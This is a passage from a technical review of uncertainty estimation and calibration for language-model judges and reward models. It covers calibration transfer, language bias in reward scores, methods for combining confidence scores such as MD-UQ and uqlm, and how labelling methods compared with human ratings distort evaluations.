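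They compared two standard corrections, both applied to the log-odds of the probability. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant, which moves every probability towards or away from 0.5. *Platt scaling* multiplies them by one constant and adds another, so it can also raise or lower all the probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The table covers the 448 main transfers, with eight small judges.

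| Correction | Source of labels | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | Old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling transferred badly, probably because its added constant reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain. Sixteen labels from the new domain removed most of the harm. The new labels made much less difference for temperature scaling, so the choice of correction mattered about as much as the source of the labels.

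The best correction lowered the Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from pulling overconfident probabilities back towards 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling with labels from the old domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount.

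The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict whether a transfer would fail. In the main transfers, the correlation between this difference and the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a test that can prove a transfer has failed, but with 1,024 labels per domain it detected only 13% of the failures. Refitting the correction with 16 labels would be more useful.

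### Which cases experts should label

Labels from the new domain cost money, so it matters which cases the experts receive. Choosing the cases where a judge's total uncertainty is highest can include those where people simply disagree, and an expert's label would add little there. Lail points out that *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE both use total uncertainty.

Lail, who works at the company Composo AI, separates the two parts with a small statistical model. It treats the judge's predicted split as a number of imaginary labels, called the trust, and adds the real labels to them. The uncertainty about the next label then divides into two terms:

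H(next label) = E[ H(true split) ] + I(next label; true split)

The first term is the entropy that would remain if the true split were known. It measures disagreement among people. The second is the mutual information between the next label and the true split, which measures what the judge doesn't know about that split. Suppose a judge predicts an even split between A and B for two pairs of answers, and its prediction is given the same weight as five labels.

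| Human labels so far | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 5 for A and 5 for B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Both pairs have the same total uncertainty, but the part due to missing knowledge is almost three times as large for the first pair, so the next label should go to that pair.

Lail tested the split on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the result of 100 rolls. The estimate of missing knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. The model's stated confidence did not help predict its error, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when it gave only the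 fact that the die was weighted, although the error was almost the same in both cases.

On ChaosNLI, Lail simulated sending 10% of the sentence pairs to experts. Choosing pairs by missing knowledge removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 14.3 for simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. The judge's trust was nearly the same for every pair, so Lail's ranking also mostly followed the number of labels. The result supports separating disagreement from missing knowledge, but does not yet justify the added step of estimating how familiar a judge is with each case. ChaosNLI's labels describe the relation between sentences, and disagreement about preferences may behave differently.

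### Higher scores in less familiar languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that scoring models tended to give higher scores in languages where they were less certain. They gave four reward models and four model judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian were among the lowest. The judges' scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81.

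The usual test of a reward model doesn't reveal this problem, because it checks only whether the better of two answers in the same language gets the higher reward. Accuracy on that test often exceeded 90%. But when Zhou and colleagues used the same threshold for all languages and accepted every answer above it, the share of accepted answers differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In one case, the prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two answers took for granted that it does. A reward model gave this answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the threshold filtered out only the English version.

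The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why such shifts can remain after training. The training data compare answers to the same prompt, usually in the same language, and a constant added to all Ukrainian rewards would cancel out whenever two Ukrainian answers are compared. This doesn't explain why less common languages get higher scores.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that uncertainty was responsible. They measured it as the negative log-probability of the whole answer under the language model on which each reward model was built. Across the 23 languages, its rank correlation with the average reward was 0.81. This measure is a sum over tokens, so it also grows when the tokenizer splits a text into more tokens, which happens more in less common languages. The average per token was almost the same in every language. However, measures that don't use token probabilities also correlated with the average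 score. For two of the judges, the correlations for semantic entropy over five sampled judgements were 0.65 and 0.68.

Uncertainty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The language of an answer still helped to predict its reward after the researchers accounted for uncertainty. Within a single language, more uncertain chat answers mostly got lower rewards, the opposite of the pattern across languages.

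Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced the differences in acceptance by 61% on average. This requires a program that identifies the language, and it can mislabel text that mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi prompts in an English frame, the program labelled 44% of them as English. The lower English threshold then applied to those prompts, and the share of accepted answers rose from 50% to 75%.

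## Combining the dimensions into one score

A program that has a semantic, a factual and an alignment score for each candidate answer still needs a rule for choosing an answer. The first three columns of the table give invented confidences for three answers to the same question, and the other columns show different ways of combining them.

| Answer | Semantic | Factual | Alignment | Equal weights | Half on semantic | Half on factual | Half on alignment | Minimum |
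|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.700 | **0.750** | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.675 | **0.725** | 0.700 | **0.6** |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.700 | **0.750** | 0.5 |

Equal weights produce a three-way tie. Giving one dimension half the weight and the others a quarter each breaks the tie in favour of the answer that does best on that dimension. The developer of a medical chatbot would probably give facts the most weight, which selects B, while the developer of a companion app might prefer C. Choosing the weights means deciding how much each kind of error matters, which can't be determined from the confidences.

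An average also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so A can win even though its claims are probably false. Taking the minimum prevents this and picks B. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.29, 0.34 and 0.32, which also favours B. The product is the probability that an answer passes on all three dimensions only if each confidence is calibrated and the three kinds of error are independent. The errors often aren't independent, since a false claim can also make people like an answer less.

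All these rules depend on the scale of the scores. Squaring the alignment confidences turns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.64, 0.49 and 0.81. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC of the alignment score doesn't change, but C now ranks first under both equal weights and the minimum. Scale is especially a problem for rewards, which have no natural one. A developer has to convert them to a range such as 0 to 1, and the choice of conversion implicitly changes how much the reward counts in the combined score.

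### Two layers of agreement

*Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* proposes MD-UQ, a method that combines two measures without asking the user for weights. The program samples n candidate answers and rates the similarity of each pair as the average of the entailment probabilities in both directions. These ratings form an n × n matrix. A second language model, Llama-2-13B in the main tests, then extracts the factual claims relevant to the question from each answer. The program compares these claims in the same way to produce a second matrix.

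The two matrices can differ considerably. In one example, the question is how many students became heroes. One answer is "These three became heroes" and another lists three names. The entailment model rates their similarity at only 0.015, although both imply there were three.

The program stacks the matrices into a block of n × n × 2 numbers, called a tensor, and tries to rebuild it from R simple patterns. It does this in two ways. In *CP decomposition*, each pattern is the product of a list of numbers for the rows, one for the columns and one for the two layers. *Tucker decomposition* allows R row patterns and R column patterns in any combination and leaves the layers uncompressed. The reconstruction error is

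ε_R = ‖S − S_R‖ / ‖S‖

where S is the original tensor, S_R is the rebuilt one, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all the answers agree, every entry is 1 and a single pattern rebuilds the tensor exactly. Scattered answers need more patterns, so the error is higher. The program adds up the errors for every R from 1 to n, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of R. The final score is either the sum of the totals from the two decompositions or the smaller of them.

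The table shows this calculation for three answers, with similarity set to 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Both decompositions give the same errors in these simple cases.

| Candidate answers | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree in both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agree and one differs, in both layers | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| All differ in meaning, but their claims agree | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.70 |
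| All differ in both layers | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.39 |

Swapping the layers in the third row would give the same total, so the score doesn't show which layer contains the disagreement. The score also applies to the question as a whole, so it can't be used to choose among answers.

The second layer concerns facts, but the program never checks them against a source, so an error repeated in every answer still gets an uncertainty of zero. Both scores that MD-UQ combines are therefore semantic rather than factual.

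The researchers tested MD-UQ with five models on CoQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and compared it with six scores computed from the original answers and two computed from the extracted claims. The better version of MD-UQ had a higher AUROC than all eight in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, by at most 0.016. Beating all eight is demanding, because nobody knows in advance which will do best. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the version that takes the smaller total had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.666 for the best of the eight. The researchers report no error bars, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

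MD-UQ also beat versions that used only one layer, which suggests that the second layer helps. The gain may be small because the layers overlap. On CoQA, the average similarity was 0.54 for the original answers and 0.57 for the extracted claims. The overlap was smaller on Natural Questions, where the averages were 0.18 and 0.33, but the gains there were also mostly below 0.01.

The definition of a correct answer can change which uncertainty score performs best. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers normally counted grades above 70 as correct. With that cutoff, one of the older scores beat MD-UQ by 0.851 to 0.843 for Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA. With a cutoff of 90, MD-UQ led by 0.844 to 0.838.

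### Weights fitted to graded answers

A developer who has graded answers can let a program find the weights. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a method for doing this and supply it in a software toolkit called uqlm. Each component is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the ensemble is their weighted average:

C(x, s) = Σ w_k C_k(x, s), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1

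The components fall into three groups. Six compare an answer with further samples, by exact match, entailment or similarity of wording. Two use the token probabilities in the answer, one taking their geometric mean and the other the lowest value. In the third group, a model judge labels the answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the program converts these labels to 1, 0 or 0.5.

Some components need converting before the program can average them. For semantic entropy, the program divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one. The ten answers about Australia have an entropy of 0.90 out of a possible 2.30, which gives a confidence of 0.61. This conversion puts the score between 0 and 1 but doesn't calibrate it, so 0.61 from one component may not mean the same as 0.61 from another.

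The program can fit the weights in two ways. It can search for the weights that give the highest AUROC on the graded answers and then choose a threshold for accepting an answer. Or it can search for the weights and threshold together, maximizing the *F1 score*. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the program accepts. Either way, any errors in the grades affect the weights.

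Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. For each question, they scored one answer and used 15 more for comparison. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been in a test group. The table shows the F1 scores for answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Non-contradiction here applies to the whole answer instead of single claims.

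| Question set | Best single component | Its F1 | Ensemble F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Non-contradiction | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | Semantic entropy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | Non-contradiction | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (school science, multiple choice) | Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 |
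| PopQA | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The paper concludes that the ensemble typically beats its components. It beats most of them, but against the best component on each of the six sets, it does better on only one, ties on two and does worse on three. The best component varies by set, so an ensemble could be useful to someone who doesn't know which to choose. But anyone with enough graded answers to fit the weights could use the same answers to pick a single component.

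The shortfall on PopQA is odd because the weighted average can reproduce any single component by giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The best possible weights therefore can't do worse than the best component on the answers used for fitting. The weights probably fitted chance patterns in those answers, or the search missed the best combination. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, a standard way of combining predictors, but most of the individual components did better.

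The rankings below first place changed even more. The lowest token probability was among the best scores on Natural Questions but near the bottom on GSM8K. Similarity between sentence encodings did well on AI2-ARC and poorly on PopQA. The judges were weak throughout. On SVAMP, the better one had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. Both models in the study are old, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer judges may do better.

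### Adding an alignment score

No published method appears to combine semantic, factual and alignment scores into one number, so no such number has been tested against human ratings. MD-UQ compares answers only with each other, and uqlm uses all its components to predict whether an answer is correct.

The uqlm ensemble accepts new components, so a developer could add a rescaled reward, but getting suitable labels would be harder. If graders mark answers only as right or wrong, a kind answer and a rude one with the same facts get the same label. The fitted weight on the reward would then reflect how well the reward predicts correctness, so the weight could be close to zero even if users care a great deal about tone.

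In the example with three answers, a grader who accepts only B, which has the best facts, would increase the weight on the factual score, while one who accepts only C, which people would like best, would increase the weight on the alignment score. When the weights are fitted to graders' judgements, whoever writes the grading instructions therefore decides which errors matter. Separate labels for each dimension would at least make that decision visible, though they would cost more to collect.

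### Splitting uncertainty by cause

Low confidence can come from an ambiguous question or from missing knowledge, and these need different remedies. A third cause is random sampling, which can pick an unlikely answer. The remedy is to change the sampling settings. Some researchers score the three causes separately.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) scores uncertainty from ambiguity, missing knowledge and sampling separately, by varying one thing at a time and computing the semantic entropy of the resulting answers. For ambiguity, the model answers five rewordings of the question that are meant to keep its meaning. For missing knowledge, five versions of the model answer the question, each fine-tuned on the same data from a different random start. Both tests use greedy decoding. For sampling, one model answers the same question five times with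 random sampling. The table gives the AUROC of each score for predicting wrong answers.

| Cause | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Missing knowledge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random sampling | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The score for missing knowledge is no better than guessing on trivia, where one would expect missing knowledge to cause most errors. The five versions of the model were trained on the same data, so they may share the same gaps. The score for ambiguity does better, but it may not measure ambiguity, because a careful rewording of an ambiguous question is still ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues' objection about unreliable models and reworded questions also applies.

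The results on GSM8K are hard to interpret because Taparia and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap with the reference, as Kuhn and colleagues did. A mathematical solution can share most of the reference's wording and still reach the wrong number.

The scores for ambiguity and sampling carry some separate information on TriviaQA. When both were in their lowest third, 17% of answers were wrong, compared with 83% when both were in their highest third. However, the three scores don't add up to a measure of total uncertainty. Taparia and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question can also make random samples more varied, so the same uncertainty can raise both scores.

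In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) divide uncertainty into four sources. They have the model reword the question, clarify it if necessary, answer it and then check the answer. A program repeats these stages several times and takes a measurement at each one.

| Source | Measurement | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Difference in wording between the question and its rewordings | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
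| Ambiguity | Difference in meaning between each rewording and its clarification | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Missing knowledge | Entropy of the checked answers | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mistakes while answering | Difference between the first answers and the checked ones | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The figures here are AUROCs averaged over four small models. They measure how well each score finds difficult questions. Guo and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and called a question difficult if fewer than 70% were right. This definition helps the entropy score, because a question with half its answers right must have answers that disagree. That may be one reason entropy did so much better here than in Liu's test on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy was close to guessing.

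A high AUROC also doesn't show that the entropy of checked answers measures missing knowledge rather than another cause of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity score did badly because the test questions were short and clear. If so, a fair test needs questions whose source of uncertainty is known beforehand.

### Questions with several valid answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues published such a test, *Why Don't You Know?*, in April 2026. They started from questions with several correct answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each. One version has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out information a reader would need, for instance by replacing the names of three football tournaments with "those tournaments". Human annotators checked all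 the questions, editing 218 of the 592 ambiguous ones and rejecting 26. After this check, 539 complete sets of three remained.

The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. They measured each score by its *prediction rejection ratio*. To calculate it, they discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. The ratio compares the resulting gain in accuracy with the gain from a perfect uncertainty score, so 0 is equivalent to discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models.

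| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Disagreement with other samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

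The average of every score fell when several answers were valid. If a model names each of the two factions in the English Civil War half the time, its semantic entropy is 0.69. It would have the same entropy if it gave a right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. In general, if N valid answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log-probability of ln N. The score therefore rises with the number of valid answers, even if every answer the model gives is correct.

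The averages combine models with very different results. Semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, and barely changed for Qwen2.5 14B. For the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the published averages imply that it fell from about 0.60 to 0.25. One possible reason is that stronger models can produce more of the valid answers, so their samples are spread among them. But those two models also made few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong and 44 of the questions with several valid answers, so its results are noisier.

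Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so the scores showed less uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. They asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. The prompt's instruction to provide only the answer may be partly responsible.

The test also included a simple combination of scores, CoCoA, which in the version shown in the table multiplies the token entropy of an answer by its average disagreement with other samples. Because both scores measure uncertainty, a low value for either one can make an answer look safe, whereas a low value in a product of confidences makes it look less safe. If all the samples repeat the same error, the disagreement is zero and so is CoCoA, however high the token entropy. CoCoA improved on token entropy alone by 0.012 on questions with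 one valid answer, but the gain disappeared when all three types of question were mixed together.

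## Whether scores match human ratings

Nearly all the tests described so far compare a score with correctness labels from a program or another model, not with ratings from people. This is normal in the field. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists how 14 papers tested their uncertainty scores, and only two of the 14 used human judgements.

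A claim that a score matches human judgement therefore needs two links. The score has to track the label, and the label has to match what people would say. Both links can look strong while the score and the ratings are unrelated. If the score has a correlation of r₁ with the label, and the label has a correlation of r₂ with human ratings, the correlation between the score and the ratings can lie anywhere in the range

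r₁r₂ ± √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

When the score and the human ratings each have a correlation of 0.7 with the label, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If they have nothing in common beyond what the label captures, it is the product of the two correlations, or 0.49. It is lower when the score and the label share an error that people don't make.

### Labels from word overlap

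In many studies, researchers label an answer right or wrong by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. The researchers pick a threshold and count an answer as right if its F1 score reaches it.

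Reference answers are often a single word. If an answer of L words contains that word, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/L, and

F1 = 2 / (L + 1)

With "Canberra" as the reference, five possible answers get the following values.

| Answer | Correct? | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| It is Canberra | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | Yes | 1 | 0.29 |
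| Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra | No | 1 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | No | 0 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the full correct sentence counts as wrong and the list of three cities counts as right. No threshold on F1 sorts all five answers correctly. Recall doesn't depend on the length of the answer, but it gives full marks to a model that lists several guesses. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) pointed out this weakness in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and found that earlier studies had used word-overlap thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 1.

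The threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which uncertainty score appears best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 11,322 TriviaQA questions and varied only the ROUGE-L threshold. The negative log-probability of the whole answer looked worse than the other scores at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. This may be because short answers tend to have a higher whole-answer probability and are also more likely to be labelled correct at high thresholds. Under the F1 formula, when the reference is one word, only an answer consisting of that word alone can reach 0.8.

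Huang and colleagues propose a measure, rank-calibration, that does not require choosing an arbitrary threshold. It checks whether the average correctness of answers falls steadily as the uncertainty score rises. But it does not change the underlying correctness values, so a correct sentence with an F1 of 0.29 still counts as a poor answer.

Some errors come from the software. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of two overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero when the answer or the reference is too short. The minimum is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most references in the question sets they examined have one or two words. BLEU would give the answer "Canberra" zero even when the reference is "Canberra".

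### Which labels agree with people

To find out which labelling methods people would endorse, Santilli and colleagues drew 450 questions in equal numbers from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and a version of Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question once, and four fluent English speakers judged whether its answer meant the same as the reference. The researchers then compared these judgements with several automatic labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance:

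κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A κ of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

A model judge (Qwen2.5-72B, with Farquhar and colleagues' prompt) and AlignScore agreed best with the raters. ROUGE-L recall came next, when the answer was required to contain the whole reference. Most of the other methods based on word overlap or sentence encodings agreed poorly. At some thresholds, their agreement was no better than chance, because a badly placed threshold can give almost every answer the same label. The best threshold also differed between question sets, though AlignScore's agreement barely depended on the threshold.

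The agreement between the prompted judge and the human raters is good evidence that the judge can replace human labels on short factual questions with a clear reference answer. It is weaker evidence that the answers are true, because the raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and do no research, so they judged only whether each answer matched the reference. If the reference is wrong, both the raters and the judge will accept a wrong answer that matches it.

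Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their model judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For one question, about an actor named Sutherland, the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland", a place in Scotland. Another has the reference answer "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "(Wild) cat". A third asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without saying which year. The researchers chose these questions because the judges disagreed, so the share of questions with such problems in TriviaQA as a whole is probably much lower. Disagreement between judges still looks like an easy way to find questions that need repair.

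The two studies support AlignScore to different degrees. When Ielanskyi and colleagues labelled answers with AlignScore, the uncertainty scores ranked differently than under any other labelling method. They used its default settings with a small model and suspect that adjustments would help. Only Santilli and colleagues compared AlignScore directly with human ratings, so their result deserves more weight, but it covers only one model's answers.

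Judges can also fail on other tasks. In the COLLIE dataset, a model has to write text that meets exact constraints, which a program can check without error. Rankings of uncertainty scores based on judge labels mostly did not match those based on the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came closer. Ielanskyi and colleagues explain that the reference is only one of many texts that meet the constraints, so a valid answer can have a completely different meaning. The same difficulty should arise with letters, advice and essays, where no program can check the answer exactly.

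### Errors that scores and labels share

Labelling errors do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. A formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the scores stay in the same order as long as a + b is greater than 1. If half the answers are right and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, a and b are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78.

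Label errors lower AUROC more when the model makes few mistakes. If 90% of the answers are right and a random 10% of labels are wrong, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. With a at 0.99 and b at 0.50, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.67. The formula for random label errors by Ielanskyi and colleagues would still give 0.78 here, because it assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In their experiments, four chat models answered between 92% and 96% of SQuAD questions correctly, so accuracy this high is realistic. A strong model's low AUROC may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

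Labelling errors that depend on the same feature as an uncertainty score are worse, because they can change how the scores rank against each other. Answer length is the best-documented case. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of three words and 100 answers of eight words, half of each group are right, and every right answer contains the one-word reference. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 labels the 50 short correct answers as right and the rest as wrong. The table compares two uncertainty scores on this set. The first is the number of words, and the second ranks every right answer above every wrong one and is unrelated to length.

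| Uncertainty score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The flawed labels make a useless score and a perfect one look equally good.

Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four question sets, and the ranking of the scores changed when they changed only the labelling method. Token and character counts were competitive with the uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or sentence encodings, but ranked last when the labels came from the judge or AlignScore. The probability of the whole answer, perplexity, and small classifiers trained on the model's internal states changed rank the most. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the rank of whole-answer probability in an earlier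 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues (2023).

Researchers could also choose the labels that make their own method look best. To measure this risk, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three, first using labels from a varied group of judges and then using whichever labelling method favoured that score most.

| Score | In the top three, group of judges | In the top three, most favourable labels |
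|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |

A claim that a new score beats older ones therefore means little if the evidence comes from a single labelling method.

The table's results for answer length also complicate the case against using it. With labels from the group of judges, length still ranked in the top three in 31% of the settings, more often than perplexity. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that a model without an answer may produce longer, emptier text. If so, length helps predict errors, and removing its influence entirely would make a score look worse than it is. Santilli and colleagues asked their models for a single brief sentence, which may explain why length was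 useless with their better labels.

Besides length, Santilli and colleagues mention rare words as a possible shared cause, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. If the same model serves as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score, its mistakes could affect both. LUQ-Atomic, the variant of LUQ that works with claims, has a similar problem because it uses ChatGPT to split an answer into claims, and so does FActScore, which provides the labels. On the biographies from Yi-34B-Chat, LUQ-Atomic had a correlation of −0.80 with FActScore, compared with −0.74 for plain LUQ. Zhang and colleagues warn that the shared step may make the comparison unfair, and note that plain LUQ beats the older scores without it.

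### Averaging several judges

A judge's labels change with the model, the prompt and the random choice of tokens. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different model families and prompts, computing the AUROC of an uncertainty score with each judge's labels, and averaging the results.

The AUROC varies with the choice of judges. With a single judge, its standard deviation reached 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 on either side of the estimate. Many differences between scores in this field are smaller than that. With four judges the standard deviation was about half as large, and using more than ten brought little further benefit. All the judgements in the experiments cost about $40, so price is not a great obstacle.

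The standard deviation would halve with four judges whatever the judges were like, because of how the researchers calculated it. For each combination of model and question set, they took 14 AUROCs, one per judge call, and repeatedly drew random groups from them with replacement. The standard deviation of an average of n such draws is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging four draws always halves it. The useful finding is the standard deviation of 0.04 for a single judge. The procedure also can't detect an error that all the judges make, because averaging leaves it unchanged.

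Averaging AUROCs doesn't correct the shift towards 0.5 either. Suppose half the answers are right and each of five judges independently mislabels a random 10% of them. A score with a true AUROC of 0.85 then has a measured AUROC of about 0.78 with each judge, so the average is also about 0.78. If the program instead takes a majority vote on each label, fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong and the AUROC is 0.84. Real judges share many of their errors, so voting would help less. It still seems better than averaging for estimating how good a score is, but the spread of the separate AUROCs shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

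### Direct comparisons with human ratings

The surest way to avoid these problems is to correlate the uncertainty scores directly with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues did this for LUQ on a small scale, using 50 biographies written by Yi-34B-Chat. They recruited three raters who had master's degrees in computer science and were not involved in the project. The raters checked each sentence against reliable sources and scored it 1 for largely inaccurate, 2 for partly correct or lacking important context, or 3 for entirely accurate.

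The raters agreed well with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.793. FActScore's Pearson correlation with their ratings was 0.88. The table gives each uncertainty score's correlation with FActScore and with the human ratings. More negative values are better.

| Uncertainty score | FActScore, Pearson | People, Pearson | FActScore, Spearman | People, Spearman |
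|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | −0.73 | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.68 |
| SelfCheckNLI | −0.69 | −0.66 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Similarity of wording | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.64 |
| Eigenvalues of a similarity matrix | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Average similarity between answers | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Number of distinct meanings | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Eccentricity | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.25 |

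(SelfCheckNLI tests each sentence of an answer for contradictions with other samples. Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre.)

The uncertainty scores correlate with human ratings much as they do with FActScore, though almost all the correlations are slightly weaker. LUQ has a correlation of −0.73 with FActScore, which has a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. These two values would have allowed a correlation between LUQ and the human ratings anywhere from −0.31 to −0.97. The observed correlation is −0.69, a little stronger than the −0.64 expected if FActScore captured everything that LUQ and the raters had in common.

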